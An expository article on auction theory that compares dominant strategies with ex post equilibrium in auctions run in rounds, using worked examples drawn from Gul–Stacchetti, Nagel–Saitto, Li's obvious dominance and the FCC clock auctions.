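# Dominant strategies and round-by-round best response in iterative auctions

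## Auctions that run in rounds and the straightforward way to bid in them

An auction is a set of rules that turns bids into an allocation (who receives what) and a payment for each bidder. In some auctions, everyone submits one sealed bid. In others, bidding runs in rounds. The auctioneer announces prices, the bidders respond, and prices move until the bidding stops. Sotheby's and Christie's sell paintings in rounds, and governments have sold radio spectrum in a related way since the 1990s.

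Auction theory, a branch of game theory, studies how self-interested bidders behave under such rules and which rules a seller should choose. One goal is to find rules under which honesty is a bidder's best strategy, whatever the other bidders do. Sealed auctions with suitable payments achieve this, but auctions in rounds usually do not. In these auctions, answering honestly in every round may be a bidder's best strategy only if the others also answer honestly, and in many formats it is not the best even then.

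### Values, surplus and plans

The standard model assumes private values: each bidder knows what every bundle of items is worth to it, and learning about the other bidders would not change those values. The assumption fits some markets better than others. Parkes (2006), in *Iterative Combinatorial Auctions*, points out that the values of spectrum licences depend partly on population and technology, which are the same for every bidder, so a company can learn something about what a licence is worth from another company's bids.

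Bidder i places a value vᵢ(S), in money, on the bundle S. The bidder's surplus is this value minus its payment. A bidder that pays 7 for something it values at 10 has a surplus of 3, and one that wins nothing and pays nothing has a surplus of 0. Every bidder wants to maximize its surplus, and the model leaves out budget limits. In most of this literature, the seller wants an efficient allocation, one that maximizes the total value bidders place on the bundles they receive.

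In a direct mechanism, each participant reports its whole valuation once and the rules compute the outcome. An iterative mechanism runs in rounds, with feedback such as prices between reports. In *The English Auction with Differentiated Commodities*, Gul and Stacchetti (2000) break such an auction down into a rule that adjusts prices based on past demand and a rule that determines when the auction stops and who gets what at which price.

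In game theory, a strategy is a complete plan that specifies what a participant does after every history it might observe. "Ask for the painting at 5" is a single move, while "stay in until the price reaches my value" is a strategy. So is "stay in until my rival raises the price twice in a row, then leave". Plans like this last one have no counterpart in a sealed auction, where bidders observe nothing before they bid. Rounds therefore make more strategies possible, because they let a bidder's later behaviour depend on what another bidder did earlier.

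### Why auctioneers use rounds

Running an auction in rounds does not by itself improve bidders' incentives. Gul and Stacchetti note that, by the revelation principle, an ascending auction cannot have better strategic properties than the corresponding direct mechanism. The argument for using rounds is mostly about information.

With m items on sale, a bidder might win any of 2ᵐ − 1 bundles, which is 1,023 for ten items and more than a million for twenty. Valuing even one bundle can be hard. Parkes gives the example of an airline bidding for take-off and landing slots, which would have to solve scheduling and marketing problems to find out what each combination is worth. An efficient sealed auction requires every bidder to report all these values. In an auction with rounds, a bidder can use current prices to focus on the few bundles it might plausibly buy, and the auctioneer can often find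 an efficient allocation without any bidder working out all its values. This saves work in typical cases, but in the worst case any efficient auction may need an enormous amount of communication.

Prices also help bidders coordinate. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2018) describes a 1990 sale in which New Zealand's government offered ten nearly identical television licences in ten simultaneous sealed auctions. In each, the highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid. A company that wanted one licence had to guess which to pursue, or bid on several and risk winning too many. The sale raised 36 million dollars, against a projected 250 million. Projections are unreliable, but the bids were also erratic. One licence drew a top bid of 100,000 dollars and sold for the second-highest bid, 6 dollars. When an auction runs in rounds, bidders can see which licences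 attract the most competition and switch to others.

Open ascending auctions also offer more privacy and transparency than sealed bids. Suppose a licence is worth 1 billion dollars to one company and 100 million to the runner-up. In *An Efficient Ascending-Bid Auction for Multiple Objects*, Ausubel describes the risks if the winner writes the larger figure on a sealed bid. Newspapers may report that the government sold the licence for a tenth of its value, equipment suppliers may bargain harder with the winner, and a dishonest auctioneer may add a false bid of 997 million. Open ascending bidding reveals only that the winner's value exceeds 100 million. Participants can also check the result more easily, which Parkes says mattered a good deal to the Federal Communications Commission, the agency that sells spectrum in the United States.

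However, Parkes warns that rounds give bidders new opportunities to manipulate the auction, and regards limiting those opportunities as the biggest challenge in designing such auctions.

### Straightforward bidding for one item

The simplest way to bid in an auction with rounds is to ask, in each round, for the bundle the bidder would most want if current prices were final. Economists call this straightforward bidding, or myopic best response. At prices p, bidder i computes the surplus vᵢ(S) − p(S) for each bundle S it might buy, where vᵢ(S) is its value for S and p(S) is the sum of the prices of the items in S. It then asks for a bundle with the largest surplus, or for nothing if every bundle would leave it worse off than buying nothing. It doesn't forecast later prices or consider how its request might affect them.

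Take one item and three bidders who value it at 10, 7 and 4. The auctioneer starts the price at 0 and raises it smoothly. Below 4 all three ask for the item, because each would gain by buying. When the price reaches 4, bidder 3 has nothing left to gain and drops out. Bidders 1 and 2 stay in until 7, where bidder 2 leaves. Only one bidder remains, so the auction stops. Bidder 1 pays 7 and has a surplus of 3. (If the price moves in steps, the final figure can be off by about one step.)

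In the sealed-bid counterpart, the second-price auction that William Vickrey analysed in 1961, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If the three bidders bid 10, 7 and 4, bidder 1 again wins and pays 7. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, explain that bidding one's true value is best because a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not the price that bidder pays. Bidder 1 would still pay 7 after bidding 8, but would lose the item and the surplus of 3 by bidding 6. Bidder 2 could win only by bidding above 10, and would then pay 10 for something worth 7.

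The same reasoning applies to the rising price. If bidder 1 left early, it would forfeit its surplus, and if bidder 2 stayed past 7, it could win only at a loss. The auctioneer sees all three values in the sealed auction, but in the open one it learns that bidder 1 values the item at 7 or more without learning that the value is 10. In a similar case with values of 10, 8 and 6, Parkes observes that the third bidder need not say anything, since the other two can bid the price up past 8 by themselves.

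### The VCG payment

The second-price rule is a special case of a charge that works for any number of items. Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed it in separate papers, and economists call it the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves or VCG payment. A bidder pays the value that the other bidders lose because it takes part. Let V(N) be the largest total value that any allocation can produce among the full set of bidders N, let V(N∖i) be the largest total when bidder i is absent, and let Sᵢ be the bundle bidder i receives in the efficient allocation. Then

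pᵢ = V(N∖i) − [V(N) − vᵢ(Sᵢ)].

The first term is the total value the others could get without bidder i, and the bracket is the total value they get when bidder i takes part. In the one-item auction above, bidder 1 pays 7 − (10 − 10) = 7. Bidder 2, who wins nothing, pays 10 − (10 − 0) = 0.

Parkes gives an example with two items and five bidders. The efficient allocation gives one item to bidder 1, who values it at 30, and the other to bidder 2, who values it at 40, for a total value of 70. Without bidder 1, the best attainable total would be 65. The other bidders get a value of 40 when bidder 1 takes part, so bidder 1 pays 65 − 40 = 25. Without bidder 2, the best total would be 55. The others get 30 when bidder 2 takes part, so bidder 2 pays 55 − 30 = 25.

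Subtracting the payment from the bidder's value leaves a surplus of V(N) − V(N∖i), which for bidder 1 is 70 − 65 = 5. *Ascending Auctions and Linear Programming* (Bikhchandani, de Vries and colleagues, 2002) calls this quantity the bidder's marginal product, the amount by which its presence raises the attainable total. The bidder has an incentive to be honest because it cannot influence V(N∖i), which depends only on the other reports. The rest of its surplus is its own true value plus the reported values of the others. The auctioneer maximises exactly that sum if the bidder reports truthfully, so a false report cannot increase the bidder's surplus.

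### Market-clearing prices

An auction in rounds normally sets prices on items, so it matters whether prices alone can produce an efficient allocation. Market-clearing prices, also called Walrasian prices, let every bidder receive a bundle it most wants while no item with a positive price is left unsold. For the single item with values 10, 7 and 4, every price from 7 to 10 clears the market because it is low enough for bidder 1 to be willing to buy the item and high enough for the others to do without it. The ascending auction stops at the lowest of these prices.

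Any allocation that such prices support is efficient, and Roughgarden gives a short proof. At these prices, each bidder likes its own bundle at least as much as the one it would get under any other allocation. Summed over all bidders, total value minus total payments is therefore at least as high as under the other allocation. Total payments are also at least as high, because every item with a positive price is sold, so total value must be at least as high too.

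With more than one item, the auctioneer has to decide which prices to raise. Gul and Stacchetti illustrate their own ascending auction with two bidders and two objects, a and b:

| | a alone | b alone | a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidder 1 | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| Bidder 2 | 6 | 8 | 14 |

At prices of zero both bidders ask for both objects, so the auctioneer raises the two prices together. When each price reaches 3, bidder 1 gets a surplus of 6 from either b alone or the pair. The auctioneer could satisfy bidder 1 without a, so it raises only the price of b, to 4. Bidder 1 is then indifferent between a, b and the pair, while bidder 2 still wants both. After a slight further rise, bidder 1 would want just one object, either a or b. Together the bidders would then be asking for three objects when there are only two, so the auctioneer raises both prices again. The auction stops at 6 for a and 7 for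 b, the lowest prices that clear this market, because bidder 2 is then willing to take b alone. Bidder 1 gets a and bidder 2 gets b, for a total value of 16, the highest possible.

In the auction, bidder 1 pays its VCG payment, 14 − 8 = 6, but bidder 2 pays 7, more than its VCG payment of 12 − 8 = 4. Gul and Stacchetti report that under the condition their procedure requires, a bidder's VCG payment never exceeds the lowest market-clearing price of its bundle and can be lower.

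### Gross substitutes

That condition is gross substitutes, which Alexander Kelso and Vincent Crawford introduced in 1982. A valuation satisfies it if raising some prices never makes the bidder drop an item whose price did not rise. More precisely, suppose a bidder most wants bundle A at prices p, and some prices then rise. At least one of the bundles it most wants at the new prices must contain every item in A whose price stayed the same.

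The condition holds for a bidder who wants only one item and doesn't care which. Suppose either of two items is worth 2 to the bidder, and both together are also worth 2. If each item is priced at 1, the bidder is happy to take the first. If the price of the second then rises, the bidder has even more reason to keep asking for the first.

A bidder who needs both items violates this condition. Suppose the pair is worth 3 to this bidder and either item alone is worth nothing. When each item's price is 1, the bidder asks for both, for a surplus of 1. If the price of the second item rises to 2.5, the pair costs 3.5, so the bidder drops both items even though the price of the first has not changed.

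Roughgarden shows that no prices clear a market with these two bidders. Any market-clearing prices would have to support the efficient allocation, which gives both items to the bidder who values the pair at 3. The other bidder accepts getting nothing only if each item costs at least 2. The pair then costs at least 4, so the bidder who values it at 3 won't buy it.

*Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* presents two theorems on when market-clearing prices exist. Kelso and Crawford proved that they exist whenever every valuation satisfies gross substitutes. Gul and Stacchetti proved a near-converse in 1999. If one bidder's valuation violates gross substitutes, there are valuations for other bidders that all satisfy it but leave the market without clearing prices.

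### One round and the whole auction

Straightforward bidding worked well for all three bidders in the one-item auction, but with several items it can lead to a loss even for a bidder who computes every surplus correctly. Roughgarden describes a bidder who values a pair of items at 100 and either one alone at nothing, competing against a rival who wants only one item and will pay up to 75 for either. While the two prices total less than 100, the first bidder's best response at current prices is to bid on both. But the rival will keep bidding until both prices reach 75, when the pair would cost 150. If the first bidder stops before then and still holds the high bid on one item, it pays for something it cannot use.

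Even under gross substitutes, a bidder may pay more than its VCG payment, and it may then gain by asking for less than it wants. In Gul and Stacchetti's example, bidder 2 pays 3 more.

In *Best-Response Mechanisms* (2011), Nisan, Schapira and colleagues ask when a player in a game should keep choosing the best response to the current moves, if all the other players do so. In *Best-Response Auctions* (2011), they ask the same question about auctions, where a bid that is best at this round's prices may be a poor move in the auction as a whole.

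## Dominant strategies and ex post equilibrium

Game theorists use two standards to judge whether bidders should bid honestly, and they differ in what they assume about the other bidders. A strategy is dominant if it is at least as good as any other, whatever strategies the other participants follow. Prescribed strategies form an ex post equilibrium if, whatever the valuations, no participant gains by deviating when the others follow theirs. For honest reporting in a sealed auction, the two standards normally coincide. When bidders can watch each other bid, honest bidding can be an ex post equilibrium without being a dominant strategy.

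### The two definitions

Dobzinski (2018), in *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation*, defines both standards for mechanisms with any finite number of rounds, in which every participant sees all earlier moves. A prescribed strategy sᵢ gives bidder i a complete plan sᵢ(vᵢ) for each valuation vᵢ it might have. Let uᵢ(vᵢ; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) be the surplus of bidder i, with valuation vᵢ, when it follows the plan πᵢ and the other bidders follow the plans π₋ᵢ. The strategy sᵢ is dominant if

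uᵢ(vᵢ; sᵢ(vᵢ), π₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(vᵢ; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for all vᵢ, πᵢ and π₋ᵢ.

The strategies s₁, …, sₙ form an ex post equilibrium if, for every bidder i,

uᵢ(vᵢ; sᵢ(vᵢ), s₋ᵢ(v₋ᵢ)) ≥ uᵢ(vᵢ; πᵢ, s₋ᵢ(v₋ᵢ)) for all vᵢ, v₋ᵢ and πᵢ.

The first inequality must hold against every combination of plans that the rules permit, while the second must hold only against plans that the prescription assigns to some valuation. A profile of dominant strategies is therefore an ex post equilibrium, but the converse can fail.

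Neither definition involves probabilities, so a bidder doesn't need to estimate what the item is worth to its rivals. Nisan explains in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* that a bidder with a dominant strategy doesn't need to know its rivals' valuations or how they behave, while a bidder in an ex post equilibrium needs to know how its rivals' behaviour depends on their valuations, but not the valuations themselves.

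Nagel and Saitto (2025) describe that extra knowledge as a substantial assumption in *As-If Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*. To predict that someone will use a dominant strategy, an economist need only assume that this person is rational, meaning that they avoid any plan if another is never worse and sometimes better. To predict an ex post equilibrium, the economist must also assume that all participants expect the same strategies from one another. A participant who is indifferent between two moves must choose the one the others expect.

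### Why the notions coincide in sealed auctions

In a direct mechanism with private values, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy exactly when it is an ex post equilibrium. A rival can only report a valuation, and a bidder who truly had that valuation would truthfully make the same report. So if truthful reporting is a best response to truthful rivals whatever their valuations, it is a best response to any reports, including false ones.

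The argument holds only if bidders have private values. If a rival's information affects what the item is worth to bidder 1, the rival's false report can mislead the auctioneer about bidder 1's value. Bidder 1 may then win and pay more than the item is worth to it, even though it reported honestly.

The argument also covers only truthful reporting, and a direct mechanism can have other ex post equilibria. Tennenholtz, in *Ex-Post Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions*, gives one for the sealed auction with VCG payments, in which each bidder truthfully reports its value for the complete set of items and reports 0 for every smaller bundle. If all its rivals do this, a bidder loses nothing by doing the same, because the rivals report no value for partial bundles.

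But this strategy isn't dominant. Suppose bidder 1 wants only item a and values it at 5, while bidder 2 values a at 1, b at 8 and the pair at 9, and reports these values honestly. If bidder 1 reports 5 for the pair and 0 for a alone, the auctioneer gives both items to bidder 2. If bidder 1 had reported honestly, bidder 1 would have won a, paid 9 − 8 = 1 and kept a surplus of 4.

### A bid that the rival can see

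Consider a second-price auction with two bidders. Bidder 1 values the item at 10 and bids first, and bidder 2 sees that bid before making its own. Suppose bidder 2 plans to bid 9 if bidder 1 bids at least 10, and 0 otherwise. If bidder 1 bids 10, it wins, pays 9 and earns a surplus of 1. If it bids 8, it wins, pays 0 and earns a surplus of 10. Truthful bidding is therefore not a dominant strategy for bidder 1.

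It is still part of an ex post equilibrium. A truthful bidder 2 bids its own value regardless of what it has seen, which leaves bidder 1 in the same position as in a sealed auction:

| Bidder 2's plan | Bidder 1's surplus from bidding 10 | Bidder 1's surplus from bidding 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful, with a value of 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Truthful, with a value of 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Truthful, with a value of 12 | 0 | 0 |
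| Bid 9 after a bid of 10 or more, otherwise 0 | 1 | 10 |

No truthful bidder would follow the plan in the last row. A bidder with a value of 9 would bid 9 in both cases, and a bidder with a value of 0 would bid 0 in both. Only bidder 1 loses its dominant strategy, because it can't react to bidder 2's bid.

The taxation principle helps explain what went wrong. Dobzinski shows that in an ex post equilibrium each bidder in effect faces a fixed menu, with a price for every bundle that depends only on the other bidders' valuations. If a bidder won the same bundle at different prices under two possible valuations, then when it had the valuation with the higher price, it would gain by bidding as if it had the other. When bidder 2 has a value of 9 and bids truthfully, bidder 1 faces a price of 9 for the item. If bidder 2 follows the contingent plan instead, the price is 9 after a high bid from bidder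 1 and 0 after a low one, so bidder 1 can lower the price by changing its own bid.

Seeing the first bid also gives bidder 2 many more possible plans. If bids are whole numbers from 0 to 12, bidder 2 has 13 possible bids in a sealed auction. If it sees bidder 1's bid first, its plan must specify a response to each of 13 possible bids, so there are 13¹³ plans, or about 300 trillion. Truthful bidders use only 13 of these. Nisan proves that the strategies in an ex post equilibrium become dominant if the rules remove every action that those strategies do not use for any valuation. In this auction, that would mean forbidding bidder 2 from basing its bid on bidder 1's.

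Not every disclosure causes this problem. Wang and Zheng (2025), in *On the Dominance of Truth-telling in Gradual Mechanisms*, study mechanisms in which participants reveal their private information step by step while learning something about the others. They start with rules under which honesty is dominant when everyone reports at once, and work out exactly when it remains dominant in the step-by-step version. Their condition, reaction-proofness, applies whenever a participant i can respond to what it has just learned about another participant, j. Holding everyone else's plans fixed, j must do at least as well by being honest as by lying, even if i responds to honesty in the worst way for j and to the lie in the best way for j. The visible-bid auction fails this condition because the worst response to an honest bid of 10 leaves bidder 1 with nothing, while the best response to a bid of 8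 gives it 10.

Wang and Zheng illustrate a harmless disclosure with a vote among candidates L, M and R. L wins if both voters report L as their favourite, R wins if both report R, and M wins otherwise. Telling voter 2 whether voter 1 reported M is harmless, because if voter 1 reported M, M wins whatever voter 2 does.

### What the revelation principle carries over

A designer can avoid the problem of contingent plans by replacing the rounds with a single report. By the revelation principle, this preserves the outcome. Nisan proves the principle by taking any mechanism with an ex post equilibrium and constructing a new one that asks each participant for its valuation and simulates the equilibrium strategies. With private values, honest reporting is dominant in the new mechanism, and honest participants get the same outcome and payments as before. In the visible-bid auction, a program could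 take both values and place the two truthful bids in turn, which gives an ordinary sealed second-price auction. Bidder 2 can then report a value of 9 or 0, but it can't submit a plan that switches between them.

The principle doesn't work in reverse, because honesty may be dominant in a direct mechanism but stop being dominant when the designer spreads the same rule over several rounds. Rubinstein, Saxena and colleagues (2020), in *Exponential Communication Separations between Notions of Selfishness*, describe a simple way this can happen. A designer can ask one series of questions to choose the allocation and a second to work out the payments. This preserves an ex post equilibrium, because in such an equilibrium the other participants' valuations determine all their answers. But it may not preserve dominance, because a rival that has seen someone's answers in the first series could change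 its own answers in the second and so alter what that person pays.

The principle also does not preserve the practical advantages of rounds. Tennenholtz warns that the translation into a direct mechanism can be exponential in size, which may make the principle of little use to someone running the auction. Rubinstein and colleagues prove that even the best mechanism with dominant strategies can need exponentially more communication than one with an ex post equilibrium.

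The principle transfers one equilibrium but doesn't establish that people will choose it. Nisan's definition requires only that some equilibrium produces the intended outcome. Tennenholtz suggests that bidders in a large VCG auction might settle on the equilibrium in which they value only the complete set of items, because truthful reporting is too much work.

### Whether contingent plans are a realistic worry

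Computer scientists who study these mechanisms often treat contingent plans as a technicality. Dobzinski calls such plans "crazy" and considers ex post equilibrium the more appropriate standard for mechanisms with rounds. *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions* (2024) distinguishes rivals who are truthful to some valuation, however arbitrary, from those whose bizarre behaviour fits no valuation. A strategy has to be optimal against the second kind to be dominant, but not to form an ex post equilibrium.

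The visible-bid example gives some support to this view. Suppose bidder 2 values the item at 3. If bidder 1 had bid 1, bidder 2 could have won with a surplus of 2, but its plan was to bid 0, so the plan can cost it money. Bidder 1 also has to anticipate the plan to exploit it. If bidder 1 bids 8 and bidder 2 instead bids truthfully with a value of 9, bidder 1 loses the item and the surplus of 1 it could have had.

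However, a small change gives a plan that costs bidder 2 nothing. Bidder 2 now bids its true value of 3 unless it sees a bid of 10 or more, in which case it bids 9. After seeing a bid of 10 it can't win at a profit, so a losing bid of 9 costs it no more than a losing bid of 3. Bidder 1 still does better by shading its bid, earning 7 from a bid of 8 but only 1 from bidding truthfully. This second plan isn't irrational, because bidder 2 is indifferent between its losing bids. The ex post equilibrium depends on bidder 2 choosing a losing bid that favours bidder 1.

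Some bidders have reasons to resolve it the other way. Wang and Zheng mention spiteful bidding, in which a bidder stays in an auction to make someone else pay more. The seller may also have an accomplice among the bidders, known as a shill, who wants the highest price that still lets a genuine bidder win. A shill who can see the top bid does best by bidding just below it. And companies that meet in one auction after another might reward low bids and punish high ones to keep prices down, a danger that Nagel and Saitto acknowledge when they argue for more transparency.

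The worry therefore seems minor when strangers meet once and can't see the bid they would need to push against. It is more serious when bids are visible and someone has a motive to react to them. (A sealed auction doesn't stop a spiteful rival from bidding 9 and raising bidder 1's payment. It only ensures that bidder 1 couldn't have avoided this by bidding 8.)

### Transparency and as-if dominance

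An auctioneer could respond by revealing as little as possible, but that has drawbacks. Nagel and Saitto call one mechanism more transparent than another if the possible sequences of moves are the same but participants learn more about earlier moves. Transparency reduces the number of possibilities a participant has to consider when comparing two moves, and makes it easier to notice an auctioneer who breaks the rules. In some laboratory experiments, people came closer to the predicted behaviour when they could see more, even though their strategies were no longer dominant.

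Transparency and dominance are hard to combine. Suppose a designer starts with a direct mechanism in which honest reporting is dominant, and reveals to everyone else whether a particular participant reported a certain valuation. Nagel and Saitto show that honest reporting stays dominant only if a participant with that valuation finds the worst possible outcome of an honest report at least as good as the best possible outcome of a false one. In a sealed second-price auction, honest bidding is no longer dominant if any information about a bid is revealed to a rival who has yet to bid.

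In 2017 the economist Shengwu Li used this comparison of worst and best outcomes to define a stricter standard, obvious dominance. Nagel and Saitto prove that if a strategy would not be obviously dominant with every move visible, making the mechanism more transparent eventually stops it from being dominant, though the ex post equilibrium remains. For a single item, the main exceptions are clock auctions, in which bidders stay in or drop out as the price rises.

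Nagel and Saitto propose an intermediate standard. They call a mechanism as-if dominant strategy if it meets two conditions:

1. Each participant has at least one strategy that would be dominant if the others behaved as though the mechanism were static, letting their moves depend only on their own private information.
2. Every combination of such strategies is an ex post equilibrium.

Under the first condition, a participant who doesn't consider that others might react sees what appears to be a dominant strategy. Experience won't necessarily correct the mistake, since rivals who never react could have produced any sequence of moves the participant might observe. Under the second condition, a more sophisticated participant has no reason to depart from its own apparently dominant strategy, even if some of the others fail to consider how their rivals might react.

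The visible-bid auction meets the first condition but fails the second. If bidder 2's bid doesn't depend on bidder 1's, bidder 1 should bid 10. But a bidder 2 with a value of 3 has many equally good strategies, including one that responds to a bid of 10 with a losing bid of 9. Against that strategy, bidder 1's truthful bid of 10 is not a best response.

The ultimatum game fails for a similar reason. One person proposes how to split a dollar, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing. If the second person's answer couldn't depend on the offer, the first should demand the whole dollar. But someone offered nothing is indifferent between accepting and rejecting, and may well reject.

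An open outcry auction, where bidders call out offers in a room, passes the test. Honest bidding isn't dominant, because a rival might react to the size of a jump in the bidding. But a bidder who ignores that possibility does best by always making the smallest offer that could put them in the lead, and stopping when that offer would exceed their value. If everyone bids this way, no one can gain by bidding differently.

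### The eBay format

Nagel and Saitto apply their standard to online auctions in which bidders arrive at different times, submit a maximum bid and may raise it later. The winner pays the second-highest bid or the seller's reserve price (the minimum the seller accepts), whichever is higher. eBay shows the losing bids, who made each bid and when, but hides the amount of the current top bid.

Suppose the hidden top bid is 10, the highest losing bid is 4 and a new bidder arrives who values the item at 6. If the site displayed the top bid, the bidder would know it couldn't win at a profit. It could stay out and leave the price at 4, or bid 9 and raise the price to 9, at no cost either way. Because the site hides the top bid, both choices are risky. If the top bid were 7, a bid of 9 would win the item for 7, which is 1 more than the bidder's value. If the top bid were 5, a bidder who stayed out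 would miss the chance to buy for 5. The bidder's best choice is to bid 6, which avoids both risks.

Nagel and Saitto turn this reasoning into an exact limit on disclosure. An auction of this type is as-if dominant strategy if and only if, for every amount β, no bidder learns whether someone else has already bid β or more until it is certain that the final price will be at least β. The auction can therefore display losing bids, since the final price can't fall below them, but not the top bid. The eBay format meets this condition, and no version of the auction that discloses more does.

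The format still doesn't give bidders a dominant strategy. A rival could plan to bid 9 if it sees that bidder 1 has bid by Tuesday, and to bid nothing otherwise. Bidder 1 would then do better to wait. The site could reveal only the reserve price if bidders are to have a dominant strategy.

The same limit protects bidders from shills, under some assumptions. Nagel and Saitto assume that bidders' values are independent draws from a distribution that meets a standard regularity condition, that the seller sets the reserve price that maximizes expected revenue, and that honest bidders each visit the site once, at different times. They prove that under these assumptions, a shill can't raise the seller's expected revenue in the eBay format. If the site revealed more to bidders, a shill would sometimes learn that the top bid was well above the current price, and could profitably bid the price up.

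### Auctions for different goods

According to Nagel and Saitto, price-adjustment auctions for several different goods fail the test. Gul and Stacchetti's auction fails because of what bidders pay. Every as-if dominant strategy must be part of an ex post equilibrium, and straightforward bidding is not an ex post equilibrium in that auction. In their example with objects a and b, if bidder 1 bids straightforwardly but bidder 2 asks only for b from the start, the auction stops when the price of b reaches 4. Bidder 2 then pays 3 less than if it had also bid straightforwardly.

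Payments can't be the whole explanation, because Ausubel's 2006 auction for different goods has an ex post equilibrium and also fails. His earlier auction for identical units passes, even when bidders can see how much their rivals have reduced their demand. The difference is probably due to how prices move. With identical units, the single price rises on a fixed schedule, so a bidder can decide in advance to give up its second unit at a price of 6 without watching its rivals. With different goods, each price depends on what the others have asked for, so a bidder that follows prices is already reacting to its rivals. The static rivals in the first condition can't react this way, and they may ask for bundles in an order that no valuation would produce. Straightforward bidding can therefore be the best reply to other straightforward bidders without being the best reply to these static rivals.

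## Keeping truthfulness dominant over many rounds, and what it costs

Truthful bidding can remain a dominant strategy in an auction with rounds. In an ascending clock auction for one item, staying in until the price reaches one's value is still dominant, even though bidders see each other stay in or drop out. The same holds when many items are sold and each bidder wants only one. When bidders want bundles, keeping truthful bidding dominant can take exponentially more communication than an ex post equilibrium requires.

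### Threats in a clock auction

In a clock auction, a bidder who leaves can't come back. Suppose bidder 1 values the item at 10, the price is 4, and a rival plans to stay in until 20 if bidder 1 is still there at 5. If bidder 1 leaves now, its surplus is 0. If it stays in until 10, it either wins at a price of at most 10 or leaves with a surplus of 0. The rival's threat can eliminate bidder 1's gain from staying, but it can't push the surplus below 0, so leaving early is never better. A rival also can't use its bids to reward bidder 1 for leaving, because the auction gives nothing to a bidder who has left.

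Staying in past 10 doesn't help bidder 1, because it could then win only at a loss. In the visible-bid auction described earlier, bidder 1 could lower its bid and still win, so the rival could reward it for doing so.

### Obvious dominance

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, turned this reasoning into obvious dominance, the stricter standard mentioned earlier. Take a bidder's honest strategy sᵢ(vᵢ) and any other plan πᵢ, and find the earliest points at which the two choose different moves. The honest strategy is obviously dominant if, at every such point, the best outcome the other plan could still bring is no better than the worst outcome honesty could still bring:

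max uᵢ(vᵢ; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≤ min uᵢ(vᵢ; sᵢ(vᵢ), π₋ᵢ).

The maximum and the minimum each range over all the rivals' plans under which play reaches that point. The deviation's best payoff and truthful bidding's worst payoff may therefore come from different rival plans, whereas ordinary dominance compares two strategies against the same plans. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every participant has an obviously dominant strategy for each valuation it might have.

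The sealed second-price auction fails this test. A bidder with a value of 10 who bids 11 might win at a price of 1, for a surplus of 9. If it bids 10, it might lose and get 0. Bidding 11 never does better than bidding 10 against the same rival bids, but to see this the bidder must compare the two bids case by case. For example, if 11 would win at a price of 8, then so would 10. Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when someone who can't make such comparisons could still recognize it as dominant. Such a person knows which outcomes each plan might lead to, but can't match the outcomes of one plan to those of another.

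Li also shows that obviously strategy-proof mechanisms are the ones a seller can run when it can make only promises that each bidder can check. A bidder in a sealed online auction may be unable to verify that the second-highest bid is real, whereas a bidder in a clock auction needs to verify only its own price.

The revelation principle does not extend to obvious dominance. Turning the clock auction into a direct mechanism gives a sealed second-price auction, which isn't obviously strategy-proof. Gul and Stacchetti's point that rounds can't improve incentives therefore holds for ordinary dominance but not for obvious dominance. Li's laboratory subjects followed the dominant strategy more often with a clock. However, *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) argues that obvious dominance can't be the whole reason, because much of the advantage also appears when people submit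 sealed bids and then watch a clock determine the outcome.

Li's main theorem about auctions covers settings in which each bidder either wins or doesn't, and a single number describes its value for winning. In these settings, every personal-clock auction gives bidders obviously dominant strategies, and every obviously strategy-proof mechanism is essentially a personal-clock auction once the designer removes any part that honest participants never reach. In a personal-clock auction, each bidder faces its own price, which can only get worse. Whenever it does, the bidder may quit and receive a fixed payment, usually zero. Prices may move at different speeds for different bidders, and one bidder's price may depend on what the others have done.

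### Jump bids

Many real auctions let a bidder speed up the clock by calling out a much higher price. Li and Dworczak (2020), in *Are Simple Mechanisms Optimal when Agents are Unsophisticated?*, show that an auction with this option is no longer obviously strategy-proof. Suppose a bidder values the item at 10 and the clock is at 3. If the bidder jumps to 6, every rival might leave at once, giving the bidder a surplus of 4. If the bidder waits, a rival might stay in past 10, leaving the bidder with a surplus of 0. Waiting is therefore not obviously dominant, because its worst outcome is worse than the best outcome of jumping.

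In Li's theorem, a personal-clock auction may offer a bidder several ways of staying in only if the bidder's price will not get any worse and at least one of those ways guarantees a win. A jump bid breaks this rule because it gives the bidder a second way of staying in while the price can still rise.

Li and Dworczak remark that a bidder who could reason case by case would not jump. This holds if each rival has a fixed price at which it will leave, because a jump can then only raise what the bidder pays. But rivals might react to a jump, as in the open outcry auction. If a rival plans to leave when it sees a jump and otherwise to stay until 20, the bidder earns 4 by jumping and 0 by waiting. Waiting is therefore not dominant in the ordinary sense either.

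A seller may want to allow jump bids anyway. The seller loses nothing if nobody jumps, and receives 6 instead of 5 if the bidder jumps to 6 when its strongest rival would have left at 5. Li and Dworczak conclude that a seller interested in revenue can do better by leaving bidders confused, regardless of how they resolve the confusion.

### Bidders who each want one thing

Clock auctions also work on a very large scale. *Deferred-Acceptance Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* (Milgrom and Segal, 2017) analyses the design that the Federal Communications Commission used to buy broadcasting rights from television stations in an auction that ended in 2017. Milgrom and Segal had both advised the agency on it. The agency paid about 10.1 billion dollars for the rights and sold the cleared spectrum to wireless companies for about 19.8 billion.

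Milgrom and Segal treat each station as having only its right to broadcast to sell. The agency offered every station a price and lowered the offers over many rounds. Whenever its offer fell, a station could leave the auction and stay on the air, possibly on a new channel. The stations still in at the end sold at their last offer. Suppose a station values its right at 5 million dollars. It gains nothing by leaving when the offer is 8 million, whereas if it stays in until the offer falls to 5 million, it either sells at a profit or leaves without a loss. Any sale below 5 million would be at a loss.

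The station can see that this strategy is best just by knowing that its offer will never rise and that it can leave whenever the offer falls. It doesn't have to understand the rule that lowers the offers, or trust the agency to follow it. No group of stations can all gain by deviating together, because the first one to deviate can't gain, whatever the others do afterwards.

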